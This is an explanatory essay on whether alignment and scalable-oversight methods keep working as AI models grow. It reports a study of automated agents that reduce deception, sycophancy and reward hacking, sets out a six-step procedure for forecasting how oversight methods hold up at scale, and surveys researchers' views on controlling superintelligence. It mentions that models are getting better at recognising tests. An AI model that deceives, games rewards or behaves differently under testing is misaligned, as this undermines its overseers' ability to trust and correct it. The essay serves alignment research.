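Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* is a recent example of testing a method on a larger model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents worked on small open models and could see their scores on several benchmarks for each problem, but the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from them.

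For deception, the agents worked on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Their best method closed 82% of the gap between the model's original scores and a perfect score. The researchers then applied a leading method to Gemma-2-9B, which is 4.5 times as large, and it again reduced deception on the hidden benchmark. Across the ten problems, the larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the improvement held every time.

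The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to carry forward, so its scores on the small models probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. They did not use Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in conversations, for that choice. In Petri's tests, the methods also reduced almost every failure on both the small and the larger models, which makes the result more convincing.

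This step shows that the methods did not depend on the quirks of one small model. This matters because a weak-to-strong method from Anthropic's April 2026 study had produced only a negligible gain on Claude Sonnet 4. But two sizes are too few to show how performance changes with size, and a method that works at 2 billion and 9 billion parameters could still fail at a thousand times that size. For some of the ten problems, the larger model also came from a different family, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

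Claude Opus 4.8, which designed the training, is also far more capable than Gemma-2-9B, whereas a test of scalable oversight needs a supervisor weaker than the model it supervises. The benchmarks defined success in advance, so no weaker judge had to decide whether a difficult answer was right. The study tests whether a training method transfers to a larger model, but it does not test assumption 8.

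In a second experiment with the roles reversed, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score on Petri's tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is direct evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one. However, the two models differed very little in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The safety score also depended on an automated audit being able to recognise bad behaviour in the stronger model.

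Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that nobody tested whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which production models go through. The researchers also could not measure failures that are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures in the next generation from information about the current one. Past generations could supply the training examples, since their successors' failures are already known.

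### A procedure for testing a forecast

Oversight researchers can use past generations in the same way. The following procedure works for debate, consultancy and critique. For weak-to-strong training, the supervisor replaces the judge, and the student's gain over its supervisor replaces the win rate.

1. Vary the gap. Keep the judge and tasks fixed, and test at least five supervised models across a wide range of ability. Then repeat the test with a second judge. Measure the judge alone and record what random guessing would score. Report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

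2. Fit the trend on older models. Leave out the newest model that is already available, and see whether the trend predicts its result. Compare this with the simplest possible forecast, that the result will be the same as last time. If the fitted line does no better, there is little reason to trust it for a model that doesn't exist yet.

3. Predict the next model's result before running the test. Write down a range, the reasons for it and the outcome that would count as a failure. In the worked example, a flat line predicts 64% and a point-for-point rise predicts 15%. With 200 games, a result of 40% would contradict both.

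4. Train the new model against the judge. Make one forecast for the prompted model and another for the trained one, and record how much training each model receives. Continue the training after the judge's approval levels off, since accuracy may fall later. A developer can do this with its own models even when outside researchers cannot.

5. Include tasks whose answers become known only later. Make a separate forecast for them, and compare the method's benefit there with its benefit on questions that have an answer key.

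6. When a forecast fails, find out which assumption failed. If the judge stopped checking the critic's claims, for example, a better line through the old scores will not help. Keep the failed forecast on record so that others can see how reliable the procedure has been.

The third step matters because a curve with two plateaus is easy to fit after the fact, whereas a prediction made in advance cannot be adjusted to match the results. The curve has four adjustable numbers: the height of the lower plateau, the two points where the line bends and the slope between them. With results from only five models, it can match almost any pattern that does not fall, including one produced by chance.

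A successful forecast supports extrapolating about the same distance again. If a line fitted on gaps of up to 400 correctly predicts the result at 500, that is some reason to trust its prediction at 600, but not at 2,000.

### What researchers expect

One of Hubinger's own forecasts held up through a large increase in scale. In early 2023, he and his co-authors argued that training a model only to predict text was unlikely to give it harmful goals of its own. In early 2024, he put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 5–10%. By November 2025, models had grown substantially without the problem appearing, and he lowered his estimate to 1–5%. He was still very worried about models trained to pursue goals over long periods, such as running a business, because developers had done little such training and so had little evidence about it. He also noted that the misaligned behaviour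 seen so far had been easy to detect, and that models were getting better at recognising tests.

Irving expects what he calls a "phase shift" when models go from human level to superintelligence. All of developers' evidence comes from below that point, so in his view it can't show whether good behaviour will continue above it. He thinks the leading companies' plans, which combine character training, scalable oversight and monitoring, could work, but he thinks nobody has a strong argument that they will. Irving says he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed about this around 2018, when Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to generalise well as it was scaled up.

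Paul Christiano, another co-author of the original debate proposal, said in a November interview (Patel, 2026) that he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution during a period of very rapid progress. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. If he is right about both the methods and the timing, the few generations for which current methods help could pass quickly.

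Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, debated scalable oversight with Irving at a conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published the discussion in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions, or any much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They can look at the same experiments and still disagree because the models tested are far weaker than the ones they are arguing about.

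None of these researchers derived their expectations from a measured trend, and their numbers are personal estimates. Still, Irving's and Christiano's caution deserves some weight because they helped invent one of the main methods. Christiano's view is also consistent with the limits of a fitted line, which can be useful for forecasting the next generation but is little help in predicting a superintelligence. If Irving is right about a phase shift, a line based on models below human level could fail soon after models pass that level, even if it predicted earlier results well.

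Researchers can look for such a shift in skills where models already outperform people, such as persuasion in text conversations. They could fit a line to results from debaters and consultants less persuasive than human experts, then check whether the line predicts how judges perform against more persuasive ones. If the trend bent near the experts' level, that would support Irving's concern for at least one skill that matters for oversight. If it did not, forecasters would have some reason to extend their lines a little beyond human level, at least for tasks where the judge can still check the evidence.
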